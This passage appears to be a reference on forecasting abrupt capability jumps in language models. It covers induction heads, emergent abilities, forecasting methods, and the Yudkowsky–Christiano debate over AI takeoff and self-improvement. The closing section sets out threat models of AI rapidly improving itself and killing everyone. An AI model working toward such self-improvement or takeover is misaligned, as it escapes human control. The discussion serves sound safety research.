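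The second was a change of training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between precursor and ability about 2.3 times longer, so a forecast of "975 steps from now" would have failed. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm signal. For a signal at step 5,000, this predicts the ability at around step 5,950, and Howe's full range is 5,550 to 6,800. Howe fixed this range in advance and tested it on five new runs at another learning rate, and all five fell within it. Nobody has explained why the ratio is close to 1.19.

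### Without knowing which ability is coming

Howe's forecast depends on knowing both the ability and its precursor, and few dangerous abilities have a known precursor. A general monitor would work without knowing either. Xu's and Yang's measures are candidates, but the evidence for them comes mainly from runs in which a single new skill was developing. A large language model acquires many skills at different times, so a general alarm might go off almost continuously. Even a correct alarm would not show whether the coming skill was dangerous or trivial.

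General signals can also measure something other than approaching grokking. Xu's *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) identifies the main directions in a network's most recent weight updates and tracks the gap between the strong and weak ones. It reports changes in this gap before grokking in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay, and in 1 of 24 without. But weight decay also usually makes these networks grok, so this comparison can't show whether the signal reflects approaching grokking or just the presence of weight decay.

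Howe ran into this problem with a general signal for grokking that used no information about the correct answers. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but on new runs it produced false alarms, and it turned out to respond mostly to changes Howe had made to the training process. Even a more specific forecaster, which gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs, gave almost none after Howe changed how the weights could grow.

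Exposing these failures took many runs, including some in which the model could never acquire the ability. A developer of a frontier model usually has one full-size run and no comparable model that is unable to acquire the ability. Howe suggests building such models by leaving out the training data that the ability requires.

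## Sudden skills beneath a smooth loss curve

A language model trains by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers usually track its progress by averaging the loss over many thousands of tokens, and this average falls smoothly for most of training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes an exception. Early in training, models with more than one layer briefly improved faster, which showed as a small bump in the loss curve. During this period they formed induction heads, the components behind the ability that Howe later forecast.

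### Induction heads

An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred in a text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the latest word is "Mrs" again. Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict "Dursley":

1. The first head adds to each token information about the token before it, so the position of "Dursley" now also contains the information that it follows "Mrs".
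2. The second head, the induction head itself, searches for a position that follows the current token, finds "Dursley" and raises its probability.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones. A standard one-layer transformer can't implement it because the second head depends on the output of the first.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. This difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. At 0.4 nats, a model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early on, compared with 1.16 times at 0.15 nats. Some predictions got worse over the same period.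 On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The matching timing alone is weak evidence that induction heads caused the improvement, especially for the large models, for which Olsson and colleagues had only 15 snapshots. They therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of both heads. One-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models acquired it earlier. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, the models lost nearly all of the benefit from earlier text, but they did not run this test on their full-scale models.

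Later work has revised the 2022 account. Many people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, but Olsson and colleagues mainly measured something else. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy depended mostly on function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads remained.

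The two kinds of head also develop differently. In the Pythia models, induction heads formed abruptly around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads formed and kept rising gradually. The jump was real but limited to a narrow ability, while the more useful ability mostly grew slowly. The early jump may still have helped, because many function-vector heads started out as induction heads.

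Induction heads still matter. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that removing them impaired a model's recall of items in order more than removing random heads did. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models that gain layers during training or reuse the same layers depend on induction heads more than standard models do. But in those models too, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did.

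Gradual change may also underlie the jump itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, cite controlled experiments in which many heads slowly developed induction-like behavior and only their combined effect was abrupt. The wait before the jump depends partly on the training setup. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer the wait grows with the square of the length of the text the model reads at once, so doubling that length roughly quadruples the wait.

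### Breakthroughs that the average hides

A skill must affect a large share of tokens to show up in the average loss. To find smaller ones, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divided the loss in two ways. They followed each example separately, and they divided the change in its loss among different directions of movement in the space of the network's weights. If $g_x$ is the slope of the loss on example $x$, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights between two snapshots, the share that belongs to direction $b$ is approximately

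$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx (b\cdot g_x)\,(b\cdot\Delta\theta)$$

The full method, called POLCA, also corrects for the curvature of the loss landscape. Adding up these shares over training gives one curve for each example and direction. A clustering algorithm then groups examples whose curves change at similar times.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They wanted to know whether the program would discover carrying, the step in which a 1 moves to the next column, without anyone telling it to look for it. They also counted the groups with a late breakthrough, meaning that improvement sped up most after step 1,000, when the average loss had leveled off:

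| Curves used to group the examples | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each example | 51% | 0% |
| Change in loss on each example | 52% | 0% |
| Loss divided among individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| Loss divided among directions (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

Random digits produce a carry almost half the time, so the groups in the first two rows barely separate additions that carry from those that don't. POLCA separates them almost perfectly. The last column is harder to interpret because it defines a breakthrough as the moment when a curve speeds up most. Even a gentle curve has such a moment, so a late breakthrough need not be sudden.

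The researchers then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of examples with a simple grammatical description. In one group, "to" or "from" comes after the first clause of a sentence. Several groups improved suddenly along one direction while the average loss was smooth.

But the total loss on the examples in these groups was smooth too. Improvement along one direction was sudden, but other directions also contributed, so the model's performance on the same examples improved gradually. These results support the idea that learning contains many small, sudden events, at least in small models. They don't show that the models suddenly gained many new abilities, which is what would matter for warning time.

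### The order in which skills appear

If models learn skills in a predictable order, a developer could anticipate a model's next skills from those it already has. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such an order in nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested snapshots of each model on 91 tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

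Researchers recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally arithmetic with several steps. Models usually learned combined tasks after learning their parts. The agreement disappeared when the researchers instead used the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

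Liu, Sun and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop without testing the model on that task during training. They used the learning curves of other tasks that the model represents similarly. On average, the predictions explained between 68 and 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. The method extracts a task's representation from prompts that a model has already answered correctly, so it can't be applied to an ability that no available model has. This seriously limits its use for forecasting new dangers.

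The study also can't show how suddenly the skills appeared, because its snapshots were about 20 billion tokens apart. Induction heads, by comparison, formed within a window of 2.5 billion tokens.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how abrupt skills could add up to the smooth loss curves of large models. Their model makes three assumptions:

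- A network has either learned a skill completely or not at all.
- It learns the most frequently needed skills first.
- The frequency with which predictions need skill $k$ follows a power law, $p_k = k^{-(\alpha+1)}/\zeta(\alpha+1)$.

Here $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Dividing by $\zeta(\alpha+1)$, the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, makes the frequencies add up to 1. With $\alpha=1$, the tenth skill is needed for a hundredth as many predictions as the first.

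Suppose each prediction needs exactly one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on those predictions from $b$ to $a$. After the network has learned the first $n$ skills, the average loss is

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

For large $n$, we can replace the sum with an integral:

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This gives

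$$L_n - a \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The loss that the network can still remove therefore falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. To find how much of it one more skill removes, divide the frequency of that skill by the combined frequency of all the skills still missing:

$$\frac{n^{-(\alpha+1)}}{n^{-\alpha}/\alpha} = \frac{\alpha}{n}$$

These are the exact shares for $\alpha=1$:

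| Skill | Share of the remaining loss it removes |
|---|---|
| 1st | 61% |
| 10th | 9.5% |
| 100th | 1.0% |
| 1,000th | 0.1% |

The first few skills produce visible steps in the loss curve. By the hundredth, the curve looks smooth, even though the network learns each skill suddenly. If each skill takes up the same number of weights, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its size, so the loss also falls smoothly as developers build larger models.

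Michaud and colleagues tested whether sudden drops in the loss on separate tasks can add up to a smooth curve, using 500 sparse parity tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the total loss fell smoothly. This confirms that it can happen, but the researchers had built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data.

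The evidence from language is less clear. In the Pythia models, the loss fell with size at a rate that implies $\alpha\approx0.083$, so the hundredth skill would remove less than a tenth of a percent of the remaining loss. When Michaud and colleagues looked at individual tokens, they found that the loss on some dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most fell at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on several skills. Gradual learning would produce the same pattern, and they acknowledge that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns comes in separate units. Even the drops at a single size could be noise, because they had only one training run per size.

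They also tried to measure the frequencies directly by sorting 10,000 predictions into groups that seemed to use the same parts of a network. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the model's prediction of −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the model but is a weak test of it.

### The Domino model and dependent skills

The quantization model suggests a way to forecast when a network will learn a skill. If the network learns all its skills in parallel, and the time each takes is inversely proportional to how often the training data require it, then an estimate of that frequency gives an estimate of when the skill will appear.

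Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found that networks can learn rare skills much sooner than this. They trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, and most of its progress came after the network had learned the common one. They attribute this to the way many optimizers adjust their step size. While the network is still learning the common task, that task determines the direction of almost every step. Afterward, only the weak signal from the rare task remains, and the optimizer scales it up to steps of normal size.

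Their Domino model takes this to the extreme. The network learns one skill at a time, in order of frequency, and each takes equally long. With $\alpha=1$ and the time for the first skill as the unit, the two models predict very different waits:

| Skill | Learned in parallel | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 100 | 10 |
| 100th | 10,000 | 100 |

When the researchers trained networks on the 500 parity tasks with the best optimizer settings, the loss fell at a rate between the two predictions. The effect also depends on the optimizer. In their simplified simulations, plain gradient descent made the wait for a skill roughly proportional to its rarity, as in the quantization model. Where the effect holds, a forecast based on frequency alone could give a date far too late for a rare dangerous skill.

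Both models also leave out the possibility that one skill makes another easier to learn. In another experiment in *Physics of Skill Learning*, a network learned the parity of two bits, the parity of two other bits, and the parity of all four together. It began to improve on the third task just after mastering the first two. When the third task used four unrelated bits, the network learned it much later. Frequency can't explain the difference, because the tasks were equally common in both cases.

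Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, include such dependence in a formula. The time to learn skill $q$ is roughly

$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}$$

where $p_q$ is the share of examples that need the skill and $\kappa_q$ is its difficulty given what the network can already do. The difficulty falls when the network acquires a useful prerequisite, so a rare skill can suddenly come within reach.

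The training data can also change which skills are prerequisites. In one of their experiments, a network could solve a harder task either by building on a simpler one or by a direct shortcut. It learned the simpler task first when the two were about equally common, but usually learned the harder task first when that task was five times as common. Liu, Sun and colleagues found a similar order across language models, but a model trained on a very different mix of data might therefore not follow it.

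### What a smooth average can and can't show

To measure how much averaging smooths a curve, Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 parity tasks with different frequencies. The total loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median task. Total loss can therefore be smooth even if the network learns every skill abruptly, just as overlapping sigmoid modes can merge into one long fall.

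Sudden skills can produce a smooth loss curve only if there are many of them and none accounts for much of the remaining loss. If each skill were ten times rarer than the one before, each would remove 90 percent of the remaining loss, and a logarithmic plot would show steps throughout. When real models form induction heads, the loss drops visibly because these heads improve so many predictions at once.

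A smooth total loss also doesn't show that a particular skill improved smoothly. Suppose a dangerous skill matters for one token in ten million, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 1. The average loss then falls by 0.0000004 nats. Nobody would notice this in the loss curve of a large model, even if the network learned the whole skill in a single step. A test of that skill alone would show the entire jump. Barez and colleagues warn, for the same reason, that a loss curve without a bump is no evidence against a sudden change.

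Averaging also doesn't show that dangerous skills appear abruptly, because the loss curve would be just as smooth if every skill improved gradually. In the quantization model, a task improves gradually if it benefits from many skills learned at different times. It improves suddenly if it depends on one skill, depends on several learned close together, or can't be done until a last essential skill is learned.

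### How many skills could jump together

Averaging smooths a curve only if the jumps happen at different times, and a shared prerequisite can make them happen together. Suppose each of 100 tasks requires one part unique to it and one part common to all of them, and a network learns one of the unique parts every thousand steps. If it learns the common part at step 10,000, ten tasks become solvable at once and the other ninety follow one by one. If it learns the common part at step 80,000, eighty tasks become solvable at once and the average score jumps from 0 to 80 percent. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not smooth the curve.

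Minniti and colleagues observed part of this effect in a network that learned 32 tasks with this structure. On one task, the network first learned the separate part, which is enough to determine the answer in half the cases. The loss then stayed at an intermediate level until the network learned the shared part, after which the loss quickly fell the rest of the way. This shows how a missing shared part can delay learning on one task, but not that the network will finish learning dozens of tasks together.

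The formula also gives a reason to expect large joint jumps to be uncommon, because a late one requires a part that is both widely useful and exceptionally hard to learn. If all 100 tasks are equally frequent, 100 times as many examples use the shared part as use any one separate part. The network should therefore learn the shared part first unless it is more than 100 times as difficult.

Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that the sudden change that produced induction heads was broader: the models were learning to combine information across layers, which would have made induction heads and several other mechanisms possible at the same time. In their large models, the change came only 1 to 2 percent of the way through training, when the models had learned few of the other parts that harder tasks require.

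## Abilities that appear at a certain model size

Induction heads appear at a certain point in a model's training, but the best-known jumps in language models appear when researchers compare finished models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could predict them just by extrapolating from smaller models.

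### Two tasks from 2022

One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters and about $2\times10^{22}$ training operations. In Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion parameters and about $10^{23}$ operations.

Another was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the cause was its architecture or training objective, and suggested trying a different design. But Google's PaLM, which had much the same design, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and $2.5\times10^{24}$ operations. GPT-3's developers had mistaken a plateau for a limit, much as Lenski and Travisano did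 with their bacteria.

Wei and colleagues warned that these thresholds are not fixed, because better training data can lower them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters outperformed the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, despite using less training compute.

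### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

Many of these tests give credit only for a completely correct answer, which Wei and colleagues noted could make gradual improvement look like a jump. On six of their tasks, small models already gave the right answer more probability while their scores stayed near chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed this into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

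Suppose that an answer has $n$ tokens and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then

$$P(\text{exact match}) = p^n$$

For an answer of 30 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

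Raising accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of mistakes but barely changes the exact-match score, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the score by 70 points. A small test makes the contrast look sharper. With 100 questions, a model whose true score is 0.12 percent will most likely get none right, so it seems to lack the ability entirely. With 10,000 questions, it would get about 12 right.

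Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token, $\ell$, falls as a power of the number of parameters, which lets us calculate how quickly the exact-match score rises with model size. The probability of getting a token right is $p = e^{-\ell}$, so the score for an answer of $n$ tokens is $e^{-n\ell}$. It rises from 10 to 90 percent when $\ell$ falls by a factor of $\ln 0.1/\ln 0.9$, or about 22, regardless of $n$. A longer answer therefore moves the rise toward larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic size axis. If each tenfold increase in size halves the loss, the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes about a 28,000-fold increase in size.

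All-or-nothing scoring thus explains the long flat stretch better than it explains an abrupt rise. The rise can still look abrupt if researchers test few large models, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. They had access to four GPT-3 models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. Any improvement between those two sizes looks like a single step, just as gaps in the fossil record make gradual change look abrupt.

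### Tests on GPT-3 and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues gave the four GPT-3 models two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only completely correct answers, the score jumped for answers of four or five digits. When they instead scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed changing to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. Larger tests also showed that even the smallest model sometimes got complete answers right, and more often than chance.

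They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice metric that gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. This percentage alone is weak evidence, because it would mean little if nearly all the tests used these metrics. As a more direct test, they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities themselves, and the jumps disappeared.

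Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created apparent jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. One set of networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They produced a similar effect in transformers that classified handwritten characters by giving credit only when every character in a sequence was right.

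These experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump, as it did for GPT-3's arithmetic, but not that every jump has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may have real emergent abilities.

### When only a perfect answer is useful

For some uses, an almost correct answer is worthless. A short program with three wrong tokens, for example, may not run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, argue that in many practical and policy settings, the outcome that matters may be all-or-nothing. A smoother metric can then help forecast the jump, but what people can do with the model still changes suddenly.

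Repeated attempts can make the ability useful earlier if the user can recognize a correct answer. At 0.90 accuracy per token, the model in the table succeeds on 4 percent of attempts, but if attempts are independent, it has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. Even at 0.80, it has a 71 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. An exact-match score near zero is therefore poor evidence of safety if an attacker can check answers easily.

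### Thresholds in training loss

Du and colleagues found thresholds that remained under a smoother metric. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text, then plotted performance on 12 tasks against training loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of size.

On eight tasks, including answering questions about a given article, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On both exams, the probability assigned to the correct option also stayed at chance until about the same loss.

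Before the loss threshold, the models' Brier scores improved but got no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25 percent. Lower scores are better, and a model that puts all its probability on a wrong answer scores 2. Its score can improve a great deal if it just spreads its probability more evenly. A smoothly improving Brier score, like LaMDA's, is therefore not enough to show that a model is getting better at the task itself.

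However, once the loss fell below 2.2, scores climbed gradually as it fell further, so the plateau ended at a fairly clear point but no breakout followed. The shared threshold on four tasks is consistent with a common prerequisite, though Du and colleagues did not identify one. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so nobody can use it as a warning level for other models.

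Later reviews also conclude that scoring explains only part of the pattern. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a 2025 finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks improve predictably with scale. They add that choosing metrics carefully reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it. Barez and colleagues agree, but say it is still unclear which jumps in behavior reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

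### One size, two outcomes

Most studies of emergence train one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a low-accuracy group and a high-accuracy group. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from low to high accuracy, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

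The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact match with a smoother measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. No run succeeded below a minimum size. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but became the majority only at larger sizes.

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of public models. They replaced part of the 500-million-parameter model's final layers with random weights and retrained it 80 times on a mix of news text and 10 percent MMLU questions. Some runs ended near 0 percent on MMLU, and others reached at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better. But the runs near zero had failed to give answers in the required format,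 so the split reflects whether the model learned to take the test more than what it knew.

These results suggest that both sides of the dispute are partly right. Individual models jump while the odds of success rise gradually, as in the invented table at the start of this reference. This makes repeated small runs valuable for early warning. If 5 percent of runs at some size acquire a skill, a single run has a 95 percent chance of missing it. The chance that every run misses it falls to 60 percent with ten runs and to less than 2 percent with 80.

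There is also direct evidence of an internal change behind some of these jumps. Baherwani and colleagues took the first snapshot of a Pythia model that could do a task and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 of its heads into the snapshot just before it. This alone recovered most of the improvement, so the change in score reflected a change in what the model attended to.

### Forecasting by fine-tuning smaller models

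If every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no trend in the scores to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues create a trend by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher training loss than models that only see a few examples in their prompt. With more fine-tuning data, they begin to beat chance at an even higher loss.

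The method describes a model's score with a line that is flat until the training loss $\ell$ falls below a threshold $E$, then rises:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E-\ell,\,0) + B$$

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Snell and colleagues fine-tune small models on different amounts of data and fit $A$, $B$, $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ to the results. They then set $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should begin to beat chance without fine-tuning.

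They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, another public model family. They fitted the curves to snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then removed the strongest snapshots to find out how far ahead the method could work. The last column converts their results into time, using Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year:

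| Task | Lead in training compute | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

These times are optimistic, because the fine-tuning experiments take time and developers often change their training methods between models. The GSM8K result is also less reliable than it looks, because one forecast failed even though another, based on weaker models, succeeded.

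Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems called APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent of them. The researchers predicted that LLaMA 2 models would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this prediction on.

The researchers don't know why fine-tuning shifts the threshold. It may speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability the model already has. The second possibility matters for safety, because tests with ordinary prompts would then underestimate what a smaller model could do after fine-tuning. The researchers also warn that the method may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

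### Newer forecasts in 2026

Later work has tried other ways to get a signal from models that seem unable to do a task. Howe used a known precursor inside small networks, one of the progress measures described earlier. Lourie and colleagues traced much of the difficulty of seeing trends in small models to poorly chosen training settings. With four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no regular relationship between size and loss. With 256, they found an accurate one in models as small as 4 million parameters. Their results concern loss rather than separate abilities, but they show that poor tuning of small models can hide a trend.

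*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the longest-range forecasts of task performance. Its method makes the test easier by giving the models hints, instead of fine-tuning them. A hint can be the first part of a worked solution, or a whole solution with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. With enough help, even weak models get some answers right, and their scores rise smoothly with the amount of help.

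The researchers fit one formula to all the scores, with and without hints:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\big(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the logarithm of training compute, $H$ is the amount of help, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, and $F$ is the floor score that weak models get. Because $C$ and $H$ are added, a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. Setting $H$ to zero gives a forecast for a larger model without help.

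Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on Delphi, a family of models trained with a single recipe at 12 levels of compute. Using models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with $10^{23}$. Their forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9 percent. A standard curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

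This is a thousandfold lead in compute, compared with about fourfold for fine-tuning. It equals more than four years of growth at fivefold a year. But the best Delphi forecasts relied on a stronger model as a teacher, which developers at the frontier may not have. They also depended on repeated training runs. The average error was 3.3 points with several random seeds at most compute levels, but 10.2 with only the original seed at each level.

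Hints also require worked solutions, so someone must already know how to do the task. For dangerous abilities, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it, but they have not tested this. Their main comparison leaves out cases where even the largest model scored zero, so it can't show how often the method would predict an ability that fails to appear.

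### How far experts still disagree

A forecast based on model size can also fail when people find a better way to use a model. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance at adding large numbers jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. But Wei and colleagues found that this kind of prompting improved results on math problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. A developer who had tested a model of that size without such prompting would have underestimated what it could do.

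The safety report, published in February 2026, accepts that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. According to the report, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to predict.

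## Precedents from human evolution and the history of technology

Experiments on today's models haven't settled how abruptly AI will improve, so people also argue from history. The most common precedent is our own species. Human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times as large, and they grew gradually over millions of years. Yet humans have built cities and gone to the Moon, while chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. If we measure capability by power over the world, our lineage spent millions of years on a plateau and then had a breakout.

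### A small change with a large effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, debated in 2021 what human evolution implies for AI. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of their impact. Evolution adds a few genes at a time, and it selected our ancestors for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, yet the resulting brains could also build nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change in a mind's design can sometimes make it far more general, and that AI developers could come across such a change too.

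Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a newer version in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron releases a certain number of new ones on average. Under the same physics, a thousand neutrons dwindle to fewer than one after 10,000 rounds if that average is 0.999, but grow to about 22 million if it is 1.001.

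For humans, the threshold may have been communication, abstract thought, or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once. AI systems have had access to language and science from the start, so they may be missing something else, such as long-term memory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows where such thresholds are, so nobody can tell how close current AI is to one. Their claim that superintelligent AI would kill everyone doesn't depend on a sudden leap. But if such a leap is possible, it's riskier to wait for clear signs of danger.

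Progress can still be slow after a threshold is crossed. If each round multiplies the number of neutrons by 1.001, the number takes 693 rounds to double. In a bomb or reactor, that takes a fraction of a second or at most minutes. If AI systems improved themselves by the same factor once a month, doubling would take 58 years. A sudden leap requires either short rounds or a factor well above 1, and we can't infer the length of the rounds or the size of the factor for AI from the human precedent.

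It is also unclear how to convert evolutionary time into engineering time. Yudkowsky notes that the last 10,000 years, in which humans went from poor tools for thought to building AI, are a very short time for evolution. He infers that AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month, or possibly an hour. If we scale evolutionary history down to the seventy years of AI research, those 10,000 years become six weeks when we count from the split between our ancestors and those of chimpanzees, about six million years ago, or about an hour and a half when we count from the origin of life. There is no clear reason to prefer either starting point, or to expect the two histories to be proportional.

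### Was evolution trying?

Christiano replies that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution never selected them for it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes the argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Evolution doesn't select traits for their benefit to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less from sharing knowledge than the group does. Selection might therefore have failed to favor simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture long ago. AI developers want useful systems and will adopt such changes as soon as they find them, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

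Christiano expects AI's impact to grow quickly but smoothly. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Before an AI that can transform the world, he expects a slightly worse one that already has an enormous effect. Yudkowsky objects that precursors often have almost no effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't planes that flew 80 percent slower than the Flyer, and a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions. He also thinks Christiano has shown only that AI might develop differently from humans, without giving a positive reason to expect smoothness.

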